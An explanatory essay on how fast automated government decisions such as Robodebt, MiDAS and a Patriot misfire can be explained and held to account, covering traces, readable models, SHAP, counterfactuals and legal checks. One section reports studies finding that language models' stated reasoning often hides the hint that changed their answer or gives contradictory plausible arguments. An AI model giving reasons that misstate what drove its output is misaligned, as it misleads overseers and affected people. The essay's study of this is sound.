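# Explaining and answering for decisions made by fast automated government systems

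## Automated state decisions, their speed, and what it means to answer for them

Governments have long used computers to keep files and calculate payments. Increasingly, they also use software to decide questions about particular people and objects, such as whether a claimant owes money, a traveller may enter the country, or a track on a radar screen is an enemy missile. Administrative law, the rules that bind public authorities when they make decisions, developed around officials who read a file, made a decision and could later explain it. Software produces results faster than such officials, or in far greater numbers. People must still be able to explain those results and must answer for the wrong ones.

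"Fast" can mean very different things here. In July 2016 Centrelink, the Australian social security agency, began to check past incomes automatically under the scheme that became known as Robodebt. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, put the scheme's output at roughly 20,000 letters a week. In March 2003 the crew of a Patriot battery, a US air-defence system, had about one minute to decide whether to fire on an object that its computer had classified as a hostile missile. The object was a British Tornado aircraft, according to a UK government summary of the accident.

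### Who or what decides

An automated decision is a public body's decision that software makes, or largely settles, using rules or a model fixed beforehand. Decision support is software that ranks, scores or recommends while an official formally decides. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes examples of both. Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN apply public-benefit eligibility rules that programmers have written into code. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and child-welfare staff decide how to respond. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and propose targets, is also decision support as long as an officer chooses the targets.

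If an officer confirms 300 recommendations in a seven-hour day, she has 84 seconds to open each file, read it, form a view and compare that view with the software's output. If she almost never departs from the recommendations, the software may in practice be making the decisions. A low rate of disagreement does not prove this, since the recommendations may be good. Stronger evidence would be whether she looks at information the software did not use, and whether she could reject a recommendation without trouble from her manager.

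Definitions differ on whether a decision counts as automated when a person is also involved. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count a process as automated even when it only produces information that a person then relies on, in whole or in part, to decide. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, uses "automated decision-making" as the general term and separates machine-assisted from machine-made decisions within it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is narrower, applying its higher standards only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. An agency that adds an official to confirm decisions may therefore fall outside those standards while the software still decides the cases, unless a court examines what the official's confirmation involved.

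An agentic system is an AI system that carries out a chain of actions towards a goal with little or no human input at each step. Rystrøm and colleagues regard such systems in government as still in their infancy. They describe Estonia's Bürokratt as an early vision of one. It is a chatbot that the state is rebuilding around a large language model so that it can fetch information from public databases on its own initiative. A debt notice is a single output that an official can check against one file, whereas an agent may look up a record, draft a message, update an entry and start a further process, and there may be no single step that is "the decision". Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight has to move from checking results afterwards to watching the system while it runs and interrupting it if necessary.

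The technology behind a piece of software does not determine its role in a decision. A neural network may only advise, while a short set of hand-written rules may refuse benefits without any official being involved. Researchers often blur this distinction. In a sample of 91 influential papers on AI in public administration, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31 per cent motivated their work with one type of system and then studied another. We can learn little about a benefits calculator from evidence that people cannot understand a neural network, and vice versa.

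### Two kinds of speed

The speed of a single decision doesn't determine how many decisions an agency makes in a day. A Patriot missile battery decides quickly but may fire only a handful of times in a war. A benefits office could take a week to process each debt by computer and still send 20,000 letters a week, if it processed enough cases at the same time.

A large volume of decisions strains review capacity, which is the number of decisions that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Suppose a proper review of a debt takes half an hour and an official works 35 hours a week. One official can review 70 debts a week, so an agency that sends 20,000 debt letters a week would need 286 officials who do nothing else. With 20 officials, it could examine 7 per cent of the letters properly or give every letter about two minutes. Before 2016 the Australian department did not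 face this choice. According to Meers and colleagues, it had the staff to investigate only about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, with a compliance officer in every investigation; under automation it expected around 783,000 assessments in 2016–17. The earlier shortage of staff had limited both how much debt the department could recover and how many mistakes it could make.

More staff would fix that kind of shortage, though they would cost money. They would have helped the Patriot crew much less, because the crew lacked time. Reviewers can divide up a caseload, but they cannot easily divide the work of understanding a single case, so extra reviewers help little when a proper review takes longer than the time available. According to the UK government summary, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had delayed firing.

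Sometimes circumstances outside a government's control set the deadline. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from a US advocacy group, lists Patriot among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Elsewhere, ARI treats the interception of incoming projectiles as a case in which physics limits the time available to respond. Centrelink faced no such deadline. Its letters asked about incomes up to six financial years old, and it could have taken another month over each one and lost very little. When a state gives speed as the reason nobody checked, it matters a great deal whether it had to be fast or was fast only because that was cheaper.

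Slow decisions also do harm. Ng reports that in US social security cases the average wait exceeded 605 days in 2017, and that 10,000 claimants died that year while waiting for a hearing. Human adjudicators are also inconsistent, with some granting 3 per cent of claims and others 88 per cent. These are serious reasons to automate, and anyone arguing for slower decisions has to address them. However, automation may not shorten the queue for long. Rystrøm and colleagues note that citizens will have software agents too, which could file requests on their behalf and raise demand beyond what agencies can process.

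### Four intervals

Decision speed alone is a poor guide to danger, because a quick decision may take effect slowly and a slow one may be impossible to correct. Four intervals describe the timing more fully: the time to decide, the time until the decision takes effect, the time until someone notices an error, and the time until someone corrects it. Each interval after the first begins when the previous one ends. The values below illustrate plausible orders of magnitude and are not measurements.

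| Decision | Time to decide | Time until it takes effect | Time until someone notices an error | Time until someone corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa refusal | Seconds for the software, minutes for the official | Hours or days, when the applicant receives it | Days, or never if the letter gives only a stock reason | Months |
| Debt notice | Under a second | Weeks, when the time for reply runs out | Weeks or months | Months for one debt, years for a faulty method |
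| Missile interception | Seconds to a minute | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Never for the people killed; weeks or months for the settings |

A reviewer can prevent harm, rather than repair it, only in the interval between a decision and its effect. When collecting a debt, an agency can make that interval as long as it likes. Even if a computer calculates the sum in a millisecond, the agency can wait sixty days before it collects. When intercepting a missile, the interval is close to zero, and the whole sequence must take place while the incoming missile is in flight. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven minutes for its Al Hussein.

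People can also notice an error without having the power to stop it. Recipients and whistleblowers raised the alarm about the Australian letters within about five months of the launch, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of a 2017 Senate committee report. But the scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

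Such delay does more harm when a system makes more decisions. If a system sends out *v* decisions a week, a share *p* of them wrong, and runs for *T* weeks before someone stops it, the number of wrong decisions is *v* × *p* × *T*. A system that sends 20,000 letters a week with an error rate of 5 per cent would make 26,000 wrong decisions in half a year. Twenty officials spending half an hour on each case could correct these in about nineteen weeks if they already knew which decisions were wrong. Reading all 520,000 letters to find the errors would take them more than seven years.

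Real error rates can be far higher than 5 per cent. MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment-benefit fraud, falsely accused more than 40,000 residents between 2013 and 2015, and Ng puts its error rate at 93 per cent. In 2017 the state's unemployment agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review. A class action for damages settled in January 2023, about ten years after the first accusations.

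### Intelligibility, explanation, transparency and audit

Public debate tends to use "intelligibility", "explanation", "transparency" and "audit" interchangeably. Intelligibility is how well a person can understand why a decision came out as it did. It depends on the person as well as the system, since a statistician may follow a formula that means nothing to the claimant. An explanation is a statement, by a person or a machine, of what led to a decision. Transparency means that outsiders can inspect the rules, data or records. In an audit, someone independent of those who run the system examines whether it meets a given standard.

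Any of them can be present without the others. An agency may publish every line of a benefits program and still leave it unintelligible. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for a person to follow. A letter may give a clear explanation that is false. Auditors may feed test cases into a closed system and show that it treats women worse than men, but be unable to tell any one woman why it refused her.

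More disclosure does not always help, either. Cobbe and colleagues describe "strategic opacity", in which an organisation deliberately presents information in an inaccessible way, and "inadvertent opacity", in which it does so because it failed to consider what its readers need. They add a third form of their own, "unwitting opacity", in which there is nothing to disclose because the people in charge never thought to record how they commissioned, designed or used the system.

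Their main complaint is that research has concentrated on explaining models when the fault often lies in a system's purpose or in the assumptions behind its use. The Australian case supports this, because even a perfect explanation of how debts were calculated would not have revealed the fault. Meers and colleagues found that the method of calculation had not changed, but its inputs had. Officers had once sought actual fortnightly earnings, while the automated scheme used annual income averaged over the period whenever the recipient did not supply the figures.

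Speed affects explanation, intelligibility, publication and audit differently. Software can attach an explanation to every decision as fast as it decides, but people read no faster than before, so more explanations may not make the decisions easier to understand. Publishing the rules takes the same work for ten decisions as for ten million. An audit takes weeks or months, and in that time the system may keep making decisions and its owners may change it.

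### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is therefore not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it.

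Scholars have disputed the last element, the possibility of consequences, and some think reporting and debate suffice. Bovens holds that without possible sanctions, an actor only provides information and nobody holds it to account. He uses the milder word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish but can be very effective in securing redress. He also allows that another body, often parliament, may apply the pressure.

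The definition is deliberately narrow. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later work by Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that either exists or does not. Accountability in the narrow sense is also retrospective, which distinguishes it from control. A rule that halts a system when its error rate climbs controls the system without anyone explaining anything. A state could therefore have excellent controls and no accountability, or hold conscientious hearings about a system that nobody can stop.

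Speed threatens the actor's part first, because it makes the actor hard to find. Bovens saw a "problem of many hands" even in paper bureaucracies, where many officials work on a policy and often leave before anyone discovers that it does not work. He thinks it is morally most adequate to judge each official by his or her own contribution. But when software decides a case in under a second, there may be no official who contributed to that case. People made the relevant choices earlier, when they wrote the rules, bought the product or chose the data, so a forum may have to hold the whole organisation or its head responsible.

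Forums meanwhile keep their old pace. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022)

 adds the people whom a system has harmed, along with the lawyers and advocacy groups who may speak for them. A wider forum helps with finding errors, but each body can still hear only so many cases. The 605-day wait that Ng reports built up in a system where human adjudicators heard the claims; automated decisions would bring their disputes to queues that are already long.

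The duty to explain a decision is harder to meet when nobody records the grounds at the time. An officer who confirmed 300 cases in one day will not remember any particular one a year later, and the agency can then only reconstruct what probably happened. Cobbe and colleagues propose "reviewability", which means keeping records of the human and technical steps at every stage, from the commissioning of a system to the effects of its decisions. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on this proposal because several people act at different times in an algorithmic decision. With such records, the forum can question how a decision was made, but it still needs enough time to do so.

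A court ordinarily rules only on the case before it. If a claimant waits a year for a hearing, an agency that sends 20,000 letters a week will have sent more than a million by then. Even if the claimant wins, the other recipients gain nothing unless the ruling also covers the method behind the letters.

Consequences work partly because people anticipate them. Bovens observes that actors who expect a bad verdict adjust their policies beforehand. That effect weakens when the verdict comes years after the decisions, and by then the responsible minister or manager may have moved on. In Michigan, the money came in 2023, after 1,100 of the people the state had wrongly accused had filed for bankruptcy.

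## How a machine's decision is explained

A court or an ombudsman can judge the reason for a decision only after somebody has produced one. When software has decided the case, people can print the steps that a rule-based program followed, or use a model simple enough to read directly. They can also start from the result and work out how much each input contributed to it, or find the smallest change that would have altered it. More recently, they can ask a language model to write the reason in prose. The resulting explanations are answers to different questions, so two correct explanations of one decision can seem to disagree.

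An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a benefits agency scores every application to decide which ones to investigate, and flags any application with a score of 6 or more:

score = (2 × late filings) + (1 × address changes)

One applicant has two late filings and three changes of address. The filings add 4 points to her score and the address changes add 3, for a total of 7, so the agency flags her. The average applicant has one of each and scores 3. Real systems are far more complicated, but this example is simple enough for anyone to compare an explanation with the true rule.

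### The trace of a rule-based system

A rule-based program applies human-written rules to the facts of a case. Its trace lists the rules that applied, in order, with the values they used. For this applicant, the trace shows that two late filings give 4 points and three address changes give 3. The total of 7 is at least 6, so the program flags the application. If the program writes the trace as it runs, the trace matches the calculation exactly and takes almost no extra time.

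Such explanations go back to the early expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. One of them, MYCIN, identified bacteria. Under one of its rules, a gram-negative stain and a round shape were strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that an organism was *Neisseria*. A doctor could read the rule and disagree with it. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that early systems of this kind left the harder questions to people and did not cover them in the explanation. A program might recommend a tax cut because inflation was high, without explaining how anyone had decided that inflation was high.

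Benefits software has the same gap. In the invented example, the trace of the score begins only after a person or another program has classed two filings as late. If they were classed as late because the post was slow or a clerk typed the wrong date, the trace repeats the mistake.

A trace can also accurately record how a system applied a wrong rule. Rystrøm and colleagues report that American benefits platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN typically failed because programmers had coded a rule incorrectly or the software distorted a policy. A reader has to know what the law required to find such a fault in a trace. Some faults become visible only when many cases are compared. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. The rule may catch women on maternity leave, but each woman's trace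 would look correct.

An explanation can also be too long, because a real program may apply hundreds of rules to one claim. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a type of program that allows shorter explanations. It refuses a loan if any one of several combinations of facts is present, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of missed payments overall. The lender need only show the client one combination that applied to her, however many the program contains. But if two applied and the letter mentions only one, she may fix that one and be refused again.

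### A model simple enough to read

The agency could have derived its two weights and its threshold from past cases instead of an official's judgement. The score would then be a machine-learning model, but just as easy to read. Training such a model turns past cases with known outcomes into a short list of rules or a table of points that serves as its own explanation.

Finding a short model that is also accurate takes some work. Rudin describes the task as minimising the sum of two quantities:

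share of past cases the model gets wrong + λ × number of conditions in the model

The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each condition in the model. If λ is 0.01, the model gains another condition only when that condition lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are so many possible models that analysts long relied on shortcuts, which could produce 200 conditions when five would have been enough.

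CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin and others developed, solves one version of the problem exactly. On data from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find three rules for predicting whether a person would be arrested within two years. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin compares it with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but the two had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward data.

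Because the CORELS rules are readable, anyone can see that a young man's sex and age may be enough to count against him, and a defendant can object to that. Reading the model does not answer his objection, because accuracy on past cases cannot settle whether a court ought to treat young men this way. Rudin stresses that a factor can be important in a purely predictive model without causing the outcome. If the agency's analysts learned the weight of 2 from data, they may have learned only that late filing went along with whatever they were predicting.

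Several models often fit the same data about equally well. For example, another score with the same error rate might count only late filings and flag applicants with three or more. That score would have cleared this applicant, so the full reason she was flagged includes the agency's choice of one score over the other. Neither model would show that choice.

Rystrøm and colleagues note that experts can in principle inspect a simple model such as a regression, but that a regression with thousands of variables can easily be too much for a person to take in.

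### Dividing the result among the factors

When nobody can read a model, analysts can feed it altered inputs and work out how much each factor contributed to one result. The best-known tool for this is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players (*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, 2017). SHAP takes the model, one person's data and a set of comparison cases, and gives each factor a number. The numbers add up to the difference between that person's result and the average result.

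Let F be the set of all factors, and let v(S) be the score one would expect if one knew only the values of the factors in the group S. The credit φᵢ for factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. If the applicant's facts are revealed one at a time, the sum equals the average change in the expected score when factor i is revealed, taken over every possible order. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

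Two factors can be considered in two orders. With no information about the applicant, the expected score is 3. Learning that she has two late filings raises it to 4 + 1 = 5, and then learning of her three address changes raises it to 7. In the reverse order, learning of the address changes raises it from 3 to 2 + 3 = 5, and learning of the late filings raises it to 7. Each factor adds 2 points in both orders, so each gets a credit of 2, and the credits add up to the difference of 4 between her score and the average.

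Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up a result satisfies three conditions. The credits must add up to the result, a missing factor must get nothing, and a factor's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the factor matters at least as much as before. This is an advantage over methods that guess at importance, but the credits are still hard to interpret because they depend on the comparison cases as well as on the applicant and the rule. If the agency compared her only with people who had two late filings on average, her own late filings would get no credit, even though they add 4 of her 7 points.

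The result also depends on how the factors are related. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this among the method's limitations. Suppose letters go astray when people move, so that applicants with three address changes have two late filings on average, and applicants with two late filings have two address changes on average. Learning of the applicant's three address changes now raises the expected score from 3 to 7, because one would also expect two late filings. The formula then gives 2.5 points to address changes and 1.5 to late filings. The credit has shifted because of how other people behave, even though the rule and the applicant are the same. Analysts can avoid this by assuming that the factors are independent, as the simple calculation did, but that assumption is false here.

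In some cases the credits are misleading about which factors decided the result. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) works through a small decision tree with three factors. In one case, the value of the first factor guarantees the result, whatever the values of the other two. SHAP nevertheless gives the first factor a credit of zero, the second about 0.08 and the third −0.5. The first factor gets zero because learning its value sometimes lowers the expected output and sometimes raises it, depending on what is already known, and these changes cancel out. An official who relied on those numbers would investigate the wrong facts. Because the tree was built for the purpose, it proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often it happens in a working agency.

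*The Explanation Game* (2025), an earlier paper on the same fault, attributes it to using expected outputs for v(S), not to the Shapley value itself, and concludes that people should stop using existing versions of SHAP wherever rigour is paramount. Létoffé and colleagues propose a different v(S), based on whether fixing a group of facts guarantees the result. That test would again treat the benefits applicant's late filings and address changes alike, because neither guarantees a flag without the other.

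Exact credits also become harder to compute as the number of factors grows. With 130 factors, the number of possible groups has 40 digits, so tools generally estimate the credits from samples unless the model has a convenient form. For a simple weighted sum, Lundberg and Lee show that each credit is the factor's weight times its distance from the average, which gives 2 × (2 − 1) for late filings and 1 × (3 − 1) for address changes. An agency with a model this simple hardly needs the credits, since it could publish the weights.

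### The smallest change that would alter the result

A flagged applicant probably cares less about the average applicant than about what would have cleared her. A few rows are enough to answer that:

| Late filings | Address changes | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | No |

One fewer late filing would clear her, as would two fewer address changes. The Shapley credits for the two factors were equal because they measure how far she is from the average applicant. Clearing her depends on her distance from the threshold, and each late filing accounts for twice as much of that distance as each address change.

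Wachter and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation. Their example is a bank that tells a customer it refused him a loan because he earned £30,000, and that it would have offered one if he had earned £45,000. Nobody has to understand the inside of the model. A search program takes the person's data x and the result y′ that he would have preferred, and looks for an altered set of data x′ that makes this expression as small as possible:

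λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and d measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The program keeps raising λ, the penalty for missing the preferred result, until the altered data produce a result close enough to the preferred one.

The choice of distance measure, d, strongly affects the results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the first-year grades of American law students from their earlier grades, their score on the LSAT entrance test and their race. They looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With a plain measure of distance, the search produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which no student can have. The answers became usable when they divided each change by how much the factor typically varies, and added up the changes in a way that favours altering few factors. One student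 would have needed an LSAT score of 34.0 to get an average prediction, and another would have needed a score of 33.5 and to be white.

That last answer is evidence that the network's prediction for him depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

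In the benefits example, the late filing is the smallest change if every event counts equally. If the agency counted a late filing as three times the size of an address change, removing two address changes would be the smaller change, at a distance of 2 rather than 3. The agency would then give her a different reason for the same flag. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, which would reduce this problem. Rudin objects that the most useful counterfactual is the change that is easiest for the person to make, which an agency rarely knows. Whether it is easier to save money or find a better-paid job, for example, varies from person to person.

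The applicant cannot undo a late filing from last year, either, but she can check whether the record of it is correct. Wachter and colleagues, who hold that EU data protection law contains no binding right to an explanation, think counterfactuals can help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. They are very practical for contesting a decision. If the agency recorded one of the two filings as late by mistake, it should remove the flag. Correcting an error in one of the address changes would leave her at 6 points and still flagged. A counterfactual is less reliable as advice for the future, because it holds only while the agency keeps the same model and nothing else about her changes.

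She cannot learn from the credits or the counterfactuals whether the agency may lawfully count address changes at all, because both methods take the rule as given. People who have fled violence or lost their homes may move often, and correctly telling them that each move added a point would give them no reason to accept the rule.

### Reasons written by language models

A large language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. If an official asks it why the agency flagged an application, its answer will read much like an official's own reasons. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect the real basis of a decision. They add that its persuasive, humanlike tone can make it seem authoritative, which may increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Shapley credits can mislead too, but anyone with the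 model and the comparison cases can recompute them, whereas no formula connects a written explanation to the result it is meant to explain.

How an explanation can be checked depends on whether the language model took part in the decision. If the points rule flagged the applicant and a language model only turned the trace into a letter, the agency can check the letter against the trace. A letter that mentioned her frequent moves and left out her late filings would fail this check, because the moves alone would have given her 3 points. But if the language model itself read the file and recommended an investigation, there is no such trace. Researchers then have to change something in the input and see whether the answer changes and whether the written reasons mention what they changed.

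*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what changed their answers. The researchers put each multiple-choice question to a model twice, once plainly and once with a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, mentioned it in 25 per cent of those cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent. In most of these cases, a reader of the reasoning would not have known what had changed the answer.

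Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in an experiment without planted hints, reported in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. They then counted the pairs for which a model systematically answered yes to both questions, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

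The two results are compatible because the experiments counted different things. Chen and colleagues looked only at cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues looked at all their question pairs, and could detect a false reason only when it led to a contradiction. A model that always counted frequent moves against applicants, and always gave some other reason, would pass their test. Neither team used benefits files, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested, so an agency cannot take its own error rate from either paper.

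An agency can test whether a detail in a case file influenced a model's recommendation without appearing in its stated reasons. Suppose an earlier caseworker had written "difficult" in the applicant's notes. The agency could run the model several times with and without the word, and see whether the recommendation changed while the stated reasons stayed the same. This takes many runs for each possible influence, and the agency can only test for influences that someone already suspects.

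### Rudin's case for readable models, and the reply

Rudin argues that governments should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions when interpretable ones are available. She argues that an explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model, which cannot match the first in every case. If it did, the agency could use the explanation instead of the original model. If the two models agree 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether hers is one of the wrong ones.

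An explanation can predict a system's output correctly every time and still be wrong about how the system reached it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the results of COMPAS, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin thinks the accusation did not follow, because age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that never used race could produce the same pattern. People were arguing over an approximation because the company kept COMPAS secret. Rudin adds that the company's documentation suggests COMPAS would be quite readable if it were public.

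Rudin also points to everyday mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 2 per cent for a form with two entries. A judge may also need to weigh something the score leaves out. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. The official from the earlier example, who had 84 seconds for each file, could recalculate the invented benefits score and still have time to look for a wrong date, but she could do neither if she could not see how the model calculated its score.

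Rudin argues that opaque models, usually defended as more accurate, are not always needed for accuracy, at least when the data are meaningful and well organised. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, readable models performed just as well. The reason may be, she conjectures, that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This would not help an agency whose analysts cannot find the simple model.

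Rystrøm and colleagues reply that some trade-off between flexibility and readability is unavoidable, and that opaque models do better on images and other data that does not come in tables. A simple model may also reach an acceptable overall score by fitting the majority well and minorities or unusual cases poorly. That objection is serious for a government, which owes claimants in unusual circumstances the same care as everyone else.

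Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought large gains in computer vision. She proposes building networks whose reasoning people can follow, such as ones that compare parts of a bird photograph with parts of known examples. At the time, these networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on, but harder to train. Knowing only which parts of an image a network used is not enough to explain its decision. In one of her illustrations, the highlighted regions that supposedly explain why a picture shows a husky look almost the same as those that supposedly explain why the same picture shows a flute.

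Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate readable model exists, so the disagreement is narrower than it may appear. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how well readable ones perform on the same task. Debt and benefits agencies work mostly with dates, sums and counts, the kind of data for which her evidence is strongest, so it is reasonable to ask them for that comparison before they buy a model. An agency that examines satellite images has a better reason to use an opaque model. In both cases the comparison should show error rates for small groups as well as overall accuracy, since a readable model could match an opaque one on average and still do worse for those groups.

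### Checking explanations against the law

A readable model with a perfect trace may still apply a rule that the law does not allow. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) therefore proposes checking the explanation against the governing regulations. The check does not require access to the model, and it works the same way whether a neural network or a caseworker made the decision.

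A prototype for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, uses OpenAI's language model o1 to translate the regulations and the explanation in the agency's notice into logical statements. For example, one rule becomes the statement that a household is not eligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then checks the regulations, the explanation and the facts of the case. If they conflict, the solver returns a small set of clashing statements, each with its section number in the regulations. A conflict means that the stated reason cannot support the decision, though the decision may still be right on grounds that the notice failed to give.

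Researchers tested the prototype on 50 cases from California's public register of appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They reconstructed the notice and the facts from each hearing decision. To create faulty explanations, they reversed the outcome but kept the reason, so that a household with too much income became "eligible" because it had too much income. The prototype sorted consistent from inconsistent versions with a reported accuracy of 97.7 per cent. It was weaker at identifying the relevant section of the regulations, with scores ranging from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases on a scale where 1 is perfect.

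These faults were unusually easy to detect because every faulty explanation contradicted its own outcome. None was a real notice in which an agency had misstated the law. The test therefore shows that the system works on direct contradictions, but not how well it would handle a plausible notice that cites the wrong exception. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that each of their cases depended on a single provision and that logical rules cannot capture official discretion or vague legal standards. Because one language model does both translations, it might also misread the regulation and the notice in the same way, and the solver would then find no conflict.

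The invented applicant's address changes would be a harder test for the solver. If the regulations did not mention address changes, a notice that relied on them would not contradict the regulations and would pass the solver's check. To catch the problem, someone would have to add a statement that the agency may flag people only on the grounds listed. A person would first have to interpret the law to decide whether that list is complete.

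A notice can also pass the check and still be of little help to the person who receives it. In one of the 50 cases, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. His income was $2,678.41 a month, and the hearing record refers to two possible limits, $1,354 and $2,082. The prototype rightly found the explanation consistent with the regulations, but the sentence it checked gave neither figure. The man did not dispute his income, but testified that someone had told him his unemployment benefits would not count towards it.

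## Reasons given at the time and reasons found later

San Diego County could have written to the man again a month later and told him which income limit it had applied. The second letter would explain the decision only if an official or a program had compared his income with that limit before the county ended his benefits. Otherwise, the county would be giving a reason it had not used to make the decision.

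The reason for an automated decision may become clear later, provided that it existed when the agency decided. A reason thought of afterwards may support a new decision that applies from then on, but it cannot show that the agency had grounds for the old one. Courts in the United States and England take roughly this position, with exceptions that matter a good deal when software makes the decisions.

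### Four ways in which a rationale comes late

An agency may record its reasons for a decision but keep them secret. Suppose a border authority refuses a visa because an informant has linked the applicant to a smuggling ring, and it withholds this reason to protect the informant. The reason is contemporaneous, meaning that the authority recorded it when it decided, and only its disclosure is late. The delay still harms the applicant, because if the informant has confused her with her cousin, she cannot point this out. Letting a judge read the sealed file in the meantime reduces that harm, as does fixing a date for opening it.

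Investigators may also work out afterwards why a system produced a result. After the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, they had to establish why the battery's computer had classified an aircraft as a missile. Such investigations find the causes of a result, but those causes do not necessarily justify it. For example, finding that a benefits program spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights explains why it sent thousands of debt letters, but does not justify sending them.

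An agency's staff may also look for a reason that fits a result they have to defend. Suppose the invented benefits agency flags an applicant for her changes of address, and a lawyer later notices that she also failed to declare a bank account. The undeclared account might be an excellent reason to investigate her, but it played no part in the flag. Using it to defend the flag would be giving an after-the-fact rationale, even if the account exists and she should have declared it. Language models can write a fluent rationale of this kind for almost any result.

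A decision that nobody understood may turn out well. The usual example is from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to commentators, but AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move.

This kind of vindication is unusually easy in a board game. Both players agree on what counts as winning, and they find out who has won within hours. Experts can replay the position and try other moves, and the program can play as many further games as anyone wants. A bad move costs nobody their income, and Lee had no right to a reason. A debt agency wants to recover money, avoid false debts and spare people hardship, and no rule book sets how to weigh these goals against each other. Even in Go, one admired move proved little, because AlphaGo also played puzzling moves in the fourth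 game, which it lost, and those moves were bad.

### Late reasons in American courts

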